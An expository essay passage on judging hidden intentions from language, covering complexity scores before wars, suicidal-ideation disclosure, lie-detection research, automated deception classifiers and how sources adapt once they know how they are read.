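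Low complexity doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that Winston Churchill's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s was simpler than Neville Chamberlain's. The scale doesn't measure rationality, so a low score doesn't show that a leader is irrational.

### Speechwriters and deliberate simplification

Many leaders do not write their own speeches, so a complexity score may reflect the speechwriter's state of mind rather than the leader's. Suedfeld and colleagues reply that leaders usually control important statements by writing much of the text, editing drafts heavily, giving the writer firm instructions or choosing writers who think as they do. Some studies have compared leaders' private letters with their public statements from the same period and found no significant difference in complexity. The reply doesn't cover leaders such as Japanese prime ministers,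 who often deliver speeches that officials have written.

How much a speechwriter's involvement matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. A speechwriter who knows the policy may be as informative as the president for forecasting what a government will do, but is a serious problem for judging the president's stress. In either case, a new speechwriter can suddenly change the baseline. Translation seems to cause less trouble. Researchers have scored statements in Russian, German, Hungarian, French and Spanish against their official English versions and have never found a significant difference.

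Leaders may also simplify on purpose. A president may leave out the other side's case to look immovable, or include it to look reasonable. Political position also affects how simply people speak. Critics of a policy usually speak more simply than the people who have to defend it, and successful politicians often speak in more complex terms once they take office.

One way to separate stress from performance is to compare public and private documents. Stress should simplify both, while a performance should affect only the public ones. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, two studies found the difference that performance would produce and three did not. One of the two, *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995), found that the Kennedy team's private statements were significantly more complex than its public ones.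 An analyst in Moscow who had only the public statements would have underestimated how carefully the Americans were weighing their options.

The surprise attacks are evidence that not every drop in complexity is a performance. A government planning one would benefit from sounding thoughtful and open to compromise, yet the attackers' complexity fell. Stress also lowers complexity in people who have no opponent to impress, such as students approaching an exam. During periods of severe social stress, complexity has fallen even in the work of novelists and scientists writing about other subjects. But these results don't show which drops in a particular leader's speeches are involuntary.

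Suedfeld and colleagues note that a drop in the complexity of a leader's language could precede war whether the leader's thinking has narrowed or the leader has decided to sound firm, so a forecaster may not need to know which has happened. This holds only while leaders keep behaving as they did in the past, and a government that is bluffing could also choose to sound firm.

### Few crises, chosen with the outcome known

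With only five crises, the two that ended in war would have the two lowest scores one time in ten even if complexity had nothing to do with war. The messages from each crisis add detail, but they are not independent of one another. Another concern is that Suedfeld or his students did most of the early studies, as he acknowledges in his review of the field, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010).

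Because the nine cases were chosen for ending in surprise attacks, they can show how often complexity falls before an attack but not how often it falls when no attack follows. Suppose it falls before 90% of attacks and in 20% of three-month periods with no attack afterward, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If an attack follows 1% of all three-month periods, a drop in complexity raises the probability of an attack from 1% to only about 4%.

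Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, took all 175 cases of American, British or Soviet/Russian involvement in an international crisis between 1918 and 2019, rather than choosing cases by their outcome. He had enough text for 142 of them. He used a computer program called AutoIC to score the complexity of the leaders' words, and tested whether complexity in one two-month period predicted a crisis in the next.

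Lower complexity went with a higher chance of a crisis (p = 0.010), but the effect was modest. The median score during a crisis was 1.93 and the lowest was 1.29. If his coefficient of −1.07 refers to points on this scale, a drop from the median to the lowest score roughly doubles the odds of a crisis, which would raise a 10% chance to about 18%. That increase might justify reading a government's statements more closely, but it would hardly justify moving troops.

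Complexity was less useful for predicting what a government would do once a crisis had begun. Leaders with lower scores responded more severely, on a scale from words to violence, but this relationship was no longer significant when Morrison accounted for whether the crisis had begun with violence and how grave the threat was. An analyst can observe a violent start directly, so the score may add little. Leaders tended to show higher complexity during a crisis when their country's existence was threatened, which fits poorly with the idea that danger simply narrows thinking. In the Berlin crisis of 1958, American leaders had one of the lowest scores in the data and Soviet leaders one of the highest, and no war followed.

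In his dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), Morrison found that lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths. He found no statistically significant association between complexity and which side started the violence, which is what an analyst watching for an attack most needs to know.

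Computer scoring may have hidden part of the effect. In *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, Suedfeld (2010) compared human and computer scoring of statements about the 2008 war in South Ossetia. The computer was faster, but it was inaccurate enough that he still recommended human coders for forecasting how a crisis would end. In tests described in *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity*, AutoIC recognised large differences, such as those between classic works of philosophy and the words of political leaders. A small change in one leader's speeches over a few weeks is much harder to detect.

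### When a patient denies suicidal thoughts

Clinicians often have to judge a patient's state of mind from the answer to a direct question. When they ask about suicidal thoughts, the patient may have reasons not to disclose them. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed such thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Of the about 4.7 million people in these studies, 5,811 died by suicide.

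Across the studies, an estimated 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them. The table's last column, calculated from McHugh and colleagues' estimates, gives the likelihood ratio for a person who expressed none.

| Setting | Expressed suicidal thoughts, among people who later died by suicide | Expressed them, among people who did not | Likelihood ratio when a person expressed none |
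|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 41% | 14% | 0.69 |
| Psychiatric patients | 46% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Other settings | 22% | 4% | 0.81 |

Across all studies, 59% of people who died by suicide had expressed no suicidal thoughts, compared with 86% of those who did not die by suicide. In a group where 10 in every 1,000 people will die by suicide, the rate is therefore about 7 in 1,000 among those who express no suicidal thoughts and about 29 in 1,000 among those who do. A denial is weak evidence of safety, while a disclosure is considerably stronger evidence of risk.

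Many people who denied having suicidal thoughts were probably telling the truth when they were asked, so these figures do not mean that 59% of the people who died had concealed their thoughts. Suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, and the cohort studies followed people for an average of about nine years. Across individual studies, between 0 and 97% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts, so the average may not apply to a particular clinic.

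An answer also depends on the wording of the question. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* describes 332 people who answered "no" when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. On more specific follow-up questions, about 14% of them reported active suicidal thoughts. They did not necessarily lie the first time, since people differ in what they count as serious. Nearly four in five people in the sample had answered "yes" to the first question, so the 14% figure may differ in other groups.

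A person's denial of a thought is good evidence that they don't have it only if people who have such thoughts usually admit them. A clinician can't assume this, even when a patient seems calm or speaks fluently. McHugh and colleagues warn against false confidence when a distressed patient reports no suicidal thoughts. They still regard asking about such thoughts as a central clinical skill, because a patient who discloses them reveals something important about their distress, whether or not the answer predicts what will happen.

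## Judging whether a statement is a lie

Most people can barely tell from the way a person says something, such as a patient's denial to a clinician, whether it is true. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

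Listeners recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people lean towards belief because most people rarely lie, so they assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. A listener's suspicion is very weak evidence of a lie. Listeners judge 47% of lies to be false, but also 39% of true statements, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If a statement is as likely to be a lie as not, a listener's judgement that it is a lie raises that probability from 50% to about 55%.

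Police officers, detectives and judges do no better than students at detecting lies, and confident people are no more accurate than hesitant ones. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that whether a statement is judged a lie depends more on the speaker than on the person judging. Listeners believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not.

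### How lies differ from truths

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because lies leave few signs, and there is evidence for both explanations. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. Liars also avert their eyes hardly more than truth-tellers do, though many people believe that liars look away. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, give Elizabeth Holmes as an example of how such beliefs mislead. Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, was known for never breaking eye contact, and she convinced patients, journalists and investors for years before a jury convicted her of fraud.

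Most other signs are weak too. Researchers express the strength of a cue as an *effect size*, the difference between the averages for liars and truth-tellers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a median effect size of 0.10 for 88 behavioural cues, which means that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use a formula that turns an effect size into a rate of correct judgements:

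accuracy = Φ(effect size / 2)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, below a given value. The formula assumes that half of the statements are lies and that the analyst uses only this cue. The table applies the formula to effect sizes that these three teams take from earlier reviews.

| Cue | Effect size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away | 0.03 | 51% |
| Median of 88 behavioural cues | 0.10 | 52% |
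| Word categories that a computer can count | 0.26 | 55% |
| Amount of detail, in general | 0.30 | 56% |
| Details that someone could check | 0.49 | 60% |
| Amount of detail, in alibis | 0.94 | 68% |

A person's words are more useful than their appearance for judging whether they are lying. DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues in *Cues to deception* (2003). Liars were less forthcoming, told less convincing stories and seemed more tense. Their stories also contained fewer unusual details and fewer ordinary imperfections, such as admitting they had forgotten something. Many other behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

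*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 44 studies that used software to look for 79 cues in language. Liars used more words for negative emotions and fewer for things seen, heard or felt. They also distanced themselves more from the events they described. They did not sound more uncertain than truth-tellers, although many people would expect them to. The differences between liars and truth-tellers were small overall and varied with the kind of event and the speaker's motivation.

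Even these modest figures may be too high. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication can inflate them. Suppose the true effect size of a cue is 0.10 and each study compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. With so few people, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be more than six times the true effect, and averaging the estimates won't correct the error. Lob and colleagues interpret Luke's simulations as showing that the amount of detail is the only cue whose effect was not inflated.

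Some cues to deception reverse between types of text or groups of speakers. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, compared seven collections of honest and deceptive texts. Earlier research had suggested that liars use a less varied vocabulary, but in three of the collections the deceptive texts had a more varied one. The "authenticity" score from LIWC, the word-counting program, was higher for honest opinions than for deceptive ones, but higher for false stories about personal plans than for true ones. They also cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures said "I" less often than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivistic cultures said it more often. An analyst who learnt a cue from one group of speakers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another.

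### Scoring the content of a statement

Psychologists have developed several methods for judging a statement by a list of things to look for rather than by a general impression. Suppose a suspect accounts for an hour in a university library: "I took the lift to the second floor. No, the third, because it went straight past the second. It smelled of fresh paint. At ten past three I bought a coffee with my card."

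*Criteria-based content analysis* began as a way to assess children's testimony about alleged sexual abuse. A trained coder reads a transcript and scores it on a list of features that are more common in true accounts, including the amount of detail, unexpected complications and spontaneous corrections. In the library statement, the coder would mark the change from "second" to "third" as a correction and the lift missing a floor as a complication. The theory is that someone who remembers an event reports its awkward parts too, while someone who invents one is unlikely to think of such a complication and may avoid corrections for fear of sounding unsure. The main error is to treat a thin account as a false one, because an honest witness who remembers little or talks little will also score badly.

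*Reality monitoring* comes from research on memory. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that memories of real events contain more detail about sensations, place and time than memories of imagined ones. Coders therefore count such details, which here include the smell of paint, the floor and the time. The method is most likely to fail when a liar describes something that really happened on another occasion. If the suspect visited the library on Tuesday but claims it was Wednesday, he can describe the smell from memory. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars built their stories from things they had experienced.

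The *verifiability approach* relies on the liar's strategy rather than his memory. A liar wants to sound detailed but avoids details that could expose him. The coder therefore counts only activities that someone recorded, documented or witnessed, such as a card payment, and ignores details such as the smell of paint. An innocent person who was alone and bought nothing will look like a liar because he has few such activities to report. The method works without anyone checking the details, but if the police obtain the card record, it is better evidence than the coder's count.

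Loconte, Festor and colleagues put the accuracy of both criteria-based content analysis and reality monitoring at about 70%, and that of the verifiability approach at about 60%. The 70% is probably too high. Researchers classify a statement as true if it scores above a cutoff, and they have often chosen that cutoff using the same small set of statements on which they then measured accuracy. A cutoff chosen this way will usually be less accurate on new statements. Liars can also be coached to include the features that coders count.

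### Judging by detail alone

Coding a transcript takes training and time. Verschuere and colleagues tested whether untrained people could tell lies from truth by judging only how detailed a statement was. In two of their nine studies, 338 participants read alibis from students, some of whom had just pretended to steal an exam paper and claimed to have been on campus for ordinary reasons. Participants who judged honesty in any way they liked gave true and false alibis nearly the same average rating, 27 and 25 on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who rated only the detail gave true alibis an average of 37 and false ones 15.

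In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people and rated each account's detail from 0 to 10 on the spot. They classed an account as true if it scored 6 or more. This rule correctly identified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall.

Later tests gave mixed results. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) again compared detail alone with a set of four cues that included detail. Lob and colleagues, including Verschuere, compared detail with free judgement. In two of their experiments, some participants saw videos chosen to mislead them, in which truth-tellers looked away and liars looked at the interviewer.

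| Test | Accuracy using detail alone | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, with a fixed cut-off | 66% | 59% (four cues) |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, with a fixed cut-off | 67% | 64% (four cues) |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, without a cut-off | 62% | 64% (four cues) |
| Lob and colleagues, text and video | 61% | 53% (free judgement) |
| Lob and colleagues, second experiment, ordinary gaze | 84% | 57% (free judgement) |
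| Lob and colleagues, second experiment, misleading gaze | 60% | 57% (free judgement) |
| Lob and colleagues, third experiment, misleading gaze | 68% | 39% (free judgement) |

Zickfeld and Elbæk's results make it doubtful that ignoring the other cues helps much. The advantage shrank from seven percentage points to three, and it disappeared when participants had no cut-off. They did not test free judgement, so most of the evidence that judging by detail beats intuition still comes from work by Verschuere and his collaborators.

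Misleading gaze seems to have affected even people told to consider only detail. But in the second experiment, the ordinary and misleading videos also differed in detail. The original interviewers had rated true statements 7.0 for detail and false ones 3.0 in the ordinary set, compared with 6.5 and 4.5 in the misleading set. Some of the fall from 84% to 60% may therefore have occurred because the misleading set's statements were harder to judge.

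All these statements were about a recent event that honest people were able and willing to describe. An official who denies planning an invasion has no event to recount, so a lack of detail is almost no evidence of whether the denial is a lie. The rule would also fail if a liar prepared enough detail, which is more likely when being caught would have serious consequences.

### Questions that make concealment harder

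An interviewer can actively draw out signs of lying. One technique, the *strategic use of evidence*, relies on the order in which the interviewer asks questions and discloses facts.

Suppose a shop reports a theft, and the police have footage of a man entering it. If they show him the footage first, a thief and an innocent customer can both say that they went in for milk. If they first ask him to describe his afternoon, a thief may leave out the shop. The police then try to rule out innocent explanations by asking whether he went anywhere else on that street or lent anyone his coat. They mention the footage only after he has committed to his account.

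Suppose police have footage of a suspect in a shop where something was stolen, and they ask him where he went that day before showing it to him. If 60% of thieves would leave out the shop and 15% of innocent customers would forget to mention it, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 4. A suspect who was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before he answered now has an 80% chance of being guilty. If he mentions the shop, the ratio is 40/85 and the chance falls to about 32%. If the police had shown him the footage first, both thieves and innocent customers would have mentioned the shop, and his answer would have left the chance at 50%.

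In Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, a researcher named Granhag argues that someone whose account contradicts the known facts is highly likely to be trying to deceive. How likely depends on how often honest people contradict the facts too. Suppose a camera records a man in a shop where something was stolen, and he doesn't mention the shop when questioned. He may be an innocent customer who forgot a two-minute visit, or who is hiding it because he was meeting someone his wife doesn't know about. A thief who noticed the camera on his way out will mention the shop and seem honest.

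A second technique is to ask about something a liar has not prepared. Two friends who falsely claim to have had dinner together will have agreed on the restaurant and the food, but probably not on who sat nearer the door. If an interviewer asks them separately, honest friends can answer from memory, while liars have to guess. Interviewers may also encourage people to say more, or make the task harder by asking for the story in reverse order, on the theory that lying already takes more mental effort. *The Segmented Interview* (2025) proposes dividing each topic of a person's first account into smaller segments and using these for follow-up questions.

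The evidence that making lying harder in this way improves detection is disputed. Loconte, Festor and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71%, against 56% for standard interviews. Verschuere and colleagues cite a different meta-analysis, in which accuracy was 60%, or 55% after a correction for unpublished results. The corrected figure would leave hardly any advantage. Velutharambath and colleagues report that unexpected questions have given inconsistent results in collectivistic cultures.

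Interview answers may contain evidence of lying that human readers miss. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, describe a study of transcripts from interviews with unexpected questions. Ordinary readers classified 54.7% of the transcripts correctly and experts 59.4%, while computer programs trained on such transcripts reached 69.4% to 77.3%.

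An interviewer can work out beforehand how an honest person and a liar would answer a question, and ask only questions they would answer differently. Someone reading a finished speech has to rely on whatever indicators it contains. Governments can also test a source this way. For example, a government with satellite photographs of a foreign army can ask that country's ambassador where a certain division is before revealing that it knows. An analyst who only listens to broadcasts can't question the source, but can suggest questions for diplomats or reporters to ask.

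### Computer programs that look for lies

Researchers have also trained *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new statements into true and false. Loconte, Festor and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements were lies.

More advanced methods helped surprisingly little. Representing a text's meaning numerically, instead of counting its words and other simple features, raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Language models such as BERT, which researchers usually trained further on examples of lies, did 3.5 points better than traditional statistical models. Large language models did 1.2 points worse, probably because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. Loconte, Festor and colleagues think verbal lie detection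 may have an accuracy ceiling of about 70% to 75%, since both human coders and computers seem to reach it.

This ceiling is uncertain because the argument for it relies on the 71% estimate for interviewing, and the pattern would not hold with the lower estimates of 60% or 55%. The review also excludes models released after its literature search ended in March 2025. A newer model might detect contradictions or implausible claims that earlier ones missed, but it could still detect a lie only if the lie left some trace in the text.

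Existing classifiers often learn something other than lying. About a quarter of the research reports used one collection of hotel reviews, in which the real reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program can score well on this collection by learning how paid workers write, and then fail to detect a fake review written by a hotel's owner.

Testing a program on a different collection exposes this problem. Accuracy was on average 4.7 points lower in such tests, and only 24% of the classifiers in the full review had been tested this way. Some failures are much larger. Loconte, Festor and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance on a new kind of statement, for example when a program trained to detect false opinions was tested on false intentions. Programs also do worse on speakers from a culture they weren't trained on. An analyst who applied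 a program trained on students' holiday stories to a foreign minister's speeches would have no good reason to expect 74% accuracy.

Velutharambath and colleagues tried to remove the accidental differences between lies and truths. They asked people to write a persuasive argument for a factual claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report what they actually believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its author did not believe the claim, even if the claim was true. None of the usual linguistic cues correlated significantly with deception. Programs that had scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a collection of opinions performed close to chance on these arguments.

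Language models did poorly as well. Velutharambath and colleagues tried several ways of instructing them, with and without examples. On the English and German arguments, the best scores were generally between 0.53 and 0.57, while random answers would score about 0.50. One model scored higher by calling everything deceptive. With simple instructions, the models tended to call everything honest. The larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, did little better. The researchers examined one smaller model's explanations and found that it often took factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, even though they had told it that the author's intention mattered more.

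These models date from 2024, and facts may interfere less with the judgments of newer ones. The results for the older cues and programs still show that earlier success may have depended heavily on particular collections. They don't show that all lies are undetectable, because someone who writes a paragraph about camels on request has little to hide and nothing to fear, and may feel they are debating rather than lying.

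Even an accurate program may not help the person who uses it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people statements and verdicts supposedly from an AI system. Participants followed a system with 89% accuracy more than one with 54%. But the more confident the system was, the more participants departed from its verdict, especially when it called a statement a lie. Their changes made the results worse or had no effect. Participants tended to overestimate their own ability and may also have been reluctant to accuse someone of lying. In an earlier study, a program alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

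### Why laboratory lies may not resemble real ones

In most of these experiments, a researcher decides who will lie. Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves, and bad liars may usually choose not to lie. Participants also risk little, such as a small payment if they fail to convince an interviewer, while a suspect may lose his freedom.

Higher stakes could make lies either easier or harder to detect. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image depended on it. A frightened liar may therefore give more away, but he also has reason to rehearse and add convincing detail. High stakes affect honest people too. An innocent suspect in a murder case may be as tense as a guilty one, so tension that separates liars from truth-tellers in a laboratory may not do so in a police station.

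Researchers also tend to ask participants for complete inventions, which may be easier to detect than lies mixed with the truth. Loconte and Kleinberg asked 1,042 people to write a true account of an experience, such as a car accident, and a false version that would gain them an advantage, such as a larger insurance payment. The participants then marked the false parts. About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was true, and many of the lies came from the writer's other experiences. A language model that Loconte and Kleinberg trained on these accounts could tell the two versions apart only 64% of the time.

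The proportion of truth partly reflects the instructions, which told participants to alter the real event rather than invent another. Still, a person who exaggerates an injury has little reason to invent the accident as well. Most of the details a coder would count in favour of such an account are real.

Real lies would be better material, but researchers seldom know which statements are lies. Some label testimony from trial transcripts according to the outcome. If a jury disbelieved an honest defendant, his testimony is labeled a lie, and a program trained on it learns to repeat the jury's mistake. Only about 12% of the reports that Loconte, Festor and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and these came from tasks such as describing an object or taking part in a mock crime, where the lies are often the least realistic.

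The lies that matter in politics are also often of a kind researchers rarely study. About 64% of the reports dealt with fabrication, and 42% used fake reviews. A minister who says "I have signed no order to attack" while intending to sign one on Monday deceives without fabricating anything. His statement is too short to score for detail, and the records would confirm it. A reporter could learn more by asking whether he expects to sign one next week, because he would then have to admit the plan, visibly avoid the question or tell a lie that events could expose.

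## When the source knows how it is being read

A minister who stumbles over a reporter's follow-up question will have an answer ready next time. Sources can learn about any indicator, through experience or because someone publishes it, and the indicator usually becomes weaker once they do.

### How an indicator loses its value

In the April example, dates go missing in 60% of cases with a plan and 20% of cases without one, so missing dates raise the probability of a plan from 10% to 25%. Suppose governments without a plan notice that missing dates alarm their enemies. They start to drop dates as a bluff, until dates go missing in 50% of cases without a plan. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 60/50, or 1.2, and missing dates then raise the probability from 10% to only about 12%.

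Governments with a plan can do the opposite and tell their announcers to keep giving dates. If this cuts the chance of missing dates under a plan from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and missing dates raise the probability of a plan to about 14%.

| How governments have adapted | Dates missing when there is a plan | Dates missing when there is none | Probability of a plan if dates are missing | Probability of a plan if dates continue |
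|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Those without a plan bluff | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Those with a plan hide it | 30% | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Both | 30% | 50% | 6% | 13% |

In the last row the indicator has reversed, and an analyst should worry more about announcers who keep giving dates.

Bluffing is easier to notice than hiding. In 100 situations, 10 of which involve a plan, dates used to go missing 24 times. After bluffing spreads, they go missing 51 times, an increase an analyst can see without learning which governments had plans. Hiding only lowers the total from 24 to 21, which could easily be chance. An analyst who misses this change and hears the usual dates will put the chance of an attack at 5% when it is really 9%.

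### Companies that write for software

Researchers can rarely measure adaptation, because they don't know when a source learnt how analysts were reading it. Company reports are an exception. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists of words for judging the tone of financial documents. General dictionaries had worked badly because they counted words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative, although every annual report contains them. Investors' software then began to use the new lists.

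In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied whether companies changed their wording in response. A 2020 version of the study covers about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports filed in the United States between 2003 and 2016. Cao and colleagues estimated how many of a company's readers were machines by counting downloads by web crawlers and by any internet address that fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in one day. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies was one of the heaviest users, with more than half a million downloads in 12 years, according to Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*.

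The researchers compared the negative words on the 2011 list with those in a Harvard dictionary that had already been in use for years. The comparison matters because if companies with many machine readers simply had better news after 2011, negative words from both sources should have become rarer.

Companies with more machine readers tended to use fewer words from the new list, and when Cao and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, this tendency was more than three times as strong after 2011 as before. Harvard's negative words became slightly more common in the same companies, though the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared companies within an industry. Some writers may have replaced listed words with unlisted ones that a human reader would find just as gloomy.

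Companies also cut back on other words from the 2011 lists, including legal terms such as "claimant", words of uncertainty such as "contingency", and hedges such as "could". These words had been useful because reports with many of them tended to come from companies with more lawsuits, fraud or weak financial controls, but a company can remove the words without fixing those problems.

The formatting changed too. Cao and colleagues report that a one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads went with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in how easily software could process a report. Downloads by other readers had no meaningful connection with ease of processing. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a table tagged so that a program can recognise it. This adaptation helps the analyst because it makes the company's figures easier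 to find.

Managers of companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive in a sample of some 43,000 conference calls. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about word lists because the researchers had no publication date to separate earlier calls from later ones, and companies that attract machine readers may have more cheerful managers for other reasons.

A program trained to read company reports learns from texts that companies wrote before they knew about it. Cao and colleagues point out that those texts cannot contain the companies' reaction to the program. So its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy later. A source can also adapt without any decision to deceive, since training can change an AI model's wording unintentionally.

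### Teaching liars the criteria

Psychologists have produced the same effect deliberately. Criteria-based content analysis relies on a list of features that liars can also read. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) asked 45 people to describe a video. Some had seen it, some pretended to have seen it, and some pretended after learning about the criteria. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth-tellers, and a British expert in the method judged most of the informed liars' statements truthful.

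*Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, by Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with 180 schoolchildren and students. The truth-tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter while a visitor came in and wiped formulas off a blackboard. The liars had to pretend this had happened, to cover for the experimenter, who had wiped the board herself.

About half of the participants were told only to give plenty of detail. The others also learnt the criteria. The liars among them were told to invent what people had said, make up a mishap such as dropping a game piece, admit forgetting small things and correct themselves freely. The truth-tellers received similar advice about the real event. Everyone in this group then rehearsed, and the training took less than ten minutes in total.

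The table shows average scores. Under both methods, higher scores suggest a true account. The two approximate figures follow from the study's other averages.

| Group | Criteria-based score (0–15): truth-tellers | Liars | Reality monitoring score (0–5): truth-tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on detail only | 6.50 | 5.80 | 3.95 | 2.65 |
| Taught the criteria | about 7.0 | about 6.6 | 3.60 | 2.95 |

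Liars who knew the criteria scored about as high as truth-tellers who didn't. An analyst using a cut-off based on ordinary statements would therefore believe these liars about as often as honest people. Among those who knew the criteria, liars and truth-tellers no longer differed to a statistically significant degree. But the change in that difference wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't prove that the training removed it. Children aged six to eight, who learnt only three of the criteria, did not improve at all.

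Nobody taught the participants about reality monitoring. It still distinguished liars from truth-tellers, but the gap between the two groups halved. Its accuracy would have fallen from about 77% to 64%, by the formula that Loconte and colleagues use to convert effect sizes into accuracy. Both methods count descriptions of what people saw and heard as signs of truth, so a liar who prepares for one is partly prepared for the other.

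### Goffman's expression games

The sociologist Erving Goffman described this kind of contest in "Expression Games", an essay in his book *Strategic Interaction* (1969). He distinguished what people communicate on purpose from what they give off through their manner and other behaviour. In *Teoría paranoica de la observación mutua*, García Landa (2008) summarises the five moves Goffman identified.

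Suppose a foreign observer notices that the lights in a war ministry stay on late before every attack. At first the officials are working late without thinking about being watched, which Goffman calls an *unwitting move*. The observer makes a *naive move* by taking the lights at face value. When the officials find out, they make a *control move* by leaving the lights on every night. The observer grows suspicious and makes an *uncovering move* by counting the cars outside instead. The officials then make a *counter-uncovering move* by telling staff to come by tram.

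At every stage the observer looks for signs the source has forgotten to control, and a source that understands this will control them next. Goffman concluded that the observer's best evidence is "also the best evidence for the subject to tamper with". Looking for many small signs that agree with each other doesn't solve the problem, because a careful source can arrange those too. The observer may end up alternating between the fear of being too suspicious and the fear of walking into a trap.

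Goffman thought control has limits. He wrote that many people are willing to tell a bald lie but few can do it without showing it somehow. The experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined give this little support, since listeners did barely better than chance at detecting lies. If most liars do show some sign, listeners make very little use of it.

### The letters in the briefcase

In the spring of 1943, the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily and wanted Germany to expect landings in Greece and Sardinia instead. German analysts would have ignored a public hint because they knew Britain had reason to mislead them. They were more likely to trust a private letter between two generals, especially one that Britain seemed to have lost, so British intelligence used such a letter to deceive them.

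On 30 April, in Operation Mincemeat, a British submarine released a body off the coast of southern Spain, dressed as a Royal Marines officer and carrying a briefcase. The briefcase held a letter from General Archibald Nye in London to General Harold Alexander in North Africa that mentioned a coming landing in Greece. Another letter included a joke about sardines as a hint at Sardinia. The dead man's pockets held love letters, theatre tickets, a bill for an engagement ring and a note from his bank about an overdraft. Spain was neutral, but Spanish officials let the Germans copy the letters before returning them to the British.

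Nye's letter also said that the Allies would pretend to threaten Sicily as cover for one of the other landings. This was clever because Germany was bound to notice some of the real preparations against Sicily, which would normally have been evidence that Sicily was the target. But an analyst who believed the letter would expect to see those preparations whether the Allies were going to invade Sicily or only pretending to, so their likelihood ratio fell towards 1.

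German army intelligence judged the letters genuine, and in May Hitler prioritised the defence of Sardinia and southern Greece. Goebbels wrote in his diary that he didn't know whether the letter was a ruse, although the head of military intelligence insisted it was not. The British were reading German coded messages and could see that the deception was working. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July.

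It is hard to say how much difference the letters made, because they confirmed Hitler's existing fear of an attack in the Balkans, and other Allied deceptions pointed there too. But German analysts were clearly wrong to trust the letters because of the accident that had delivered them, since the British had staged it.

### Where the guessing stops

In principle, each side can always think one step further. This is most troubling if the source's only aim is to deceive. Jaworski (2019), in *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice*, recounts that at a 1964 conference of strategists and social scientists, Goffman suggested starting with this case, "implacable, ungovernable, dishonest enemies", and working back to milder ones. Daniel Ellsberg, then a defence analyst, asked why, which was a fair question because most sources have aims besides deceiving an analyst.

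A company, for instance, has to tell its shareholders about a lawsuit and may be sued if it hides one. In the published version of their study, Cao and colleagues found that companies adapted their tone more when they had more to gain from it or faced less risk of litigation. We would expect this if companies stop adapting once a further change would do them more harm than good.

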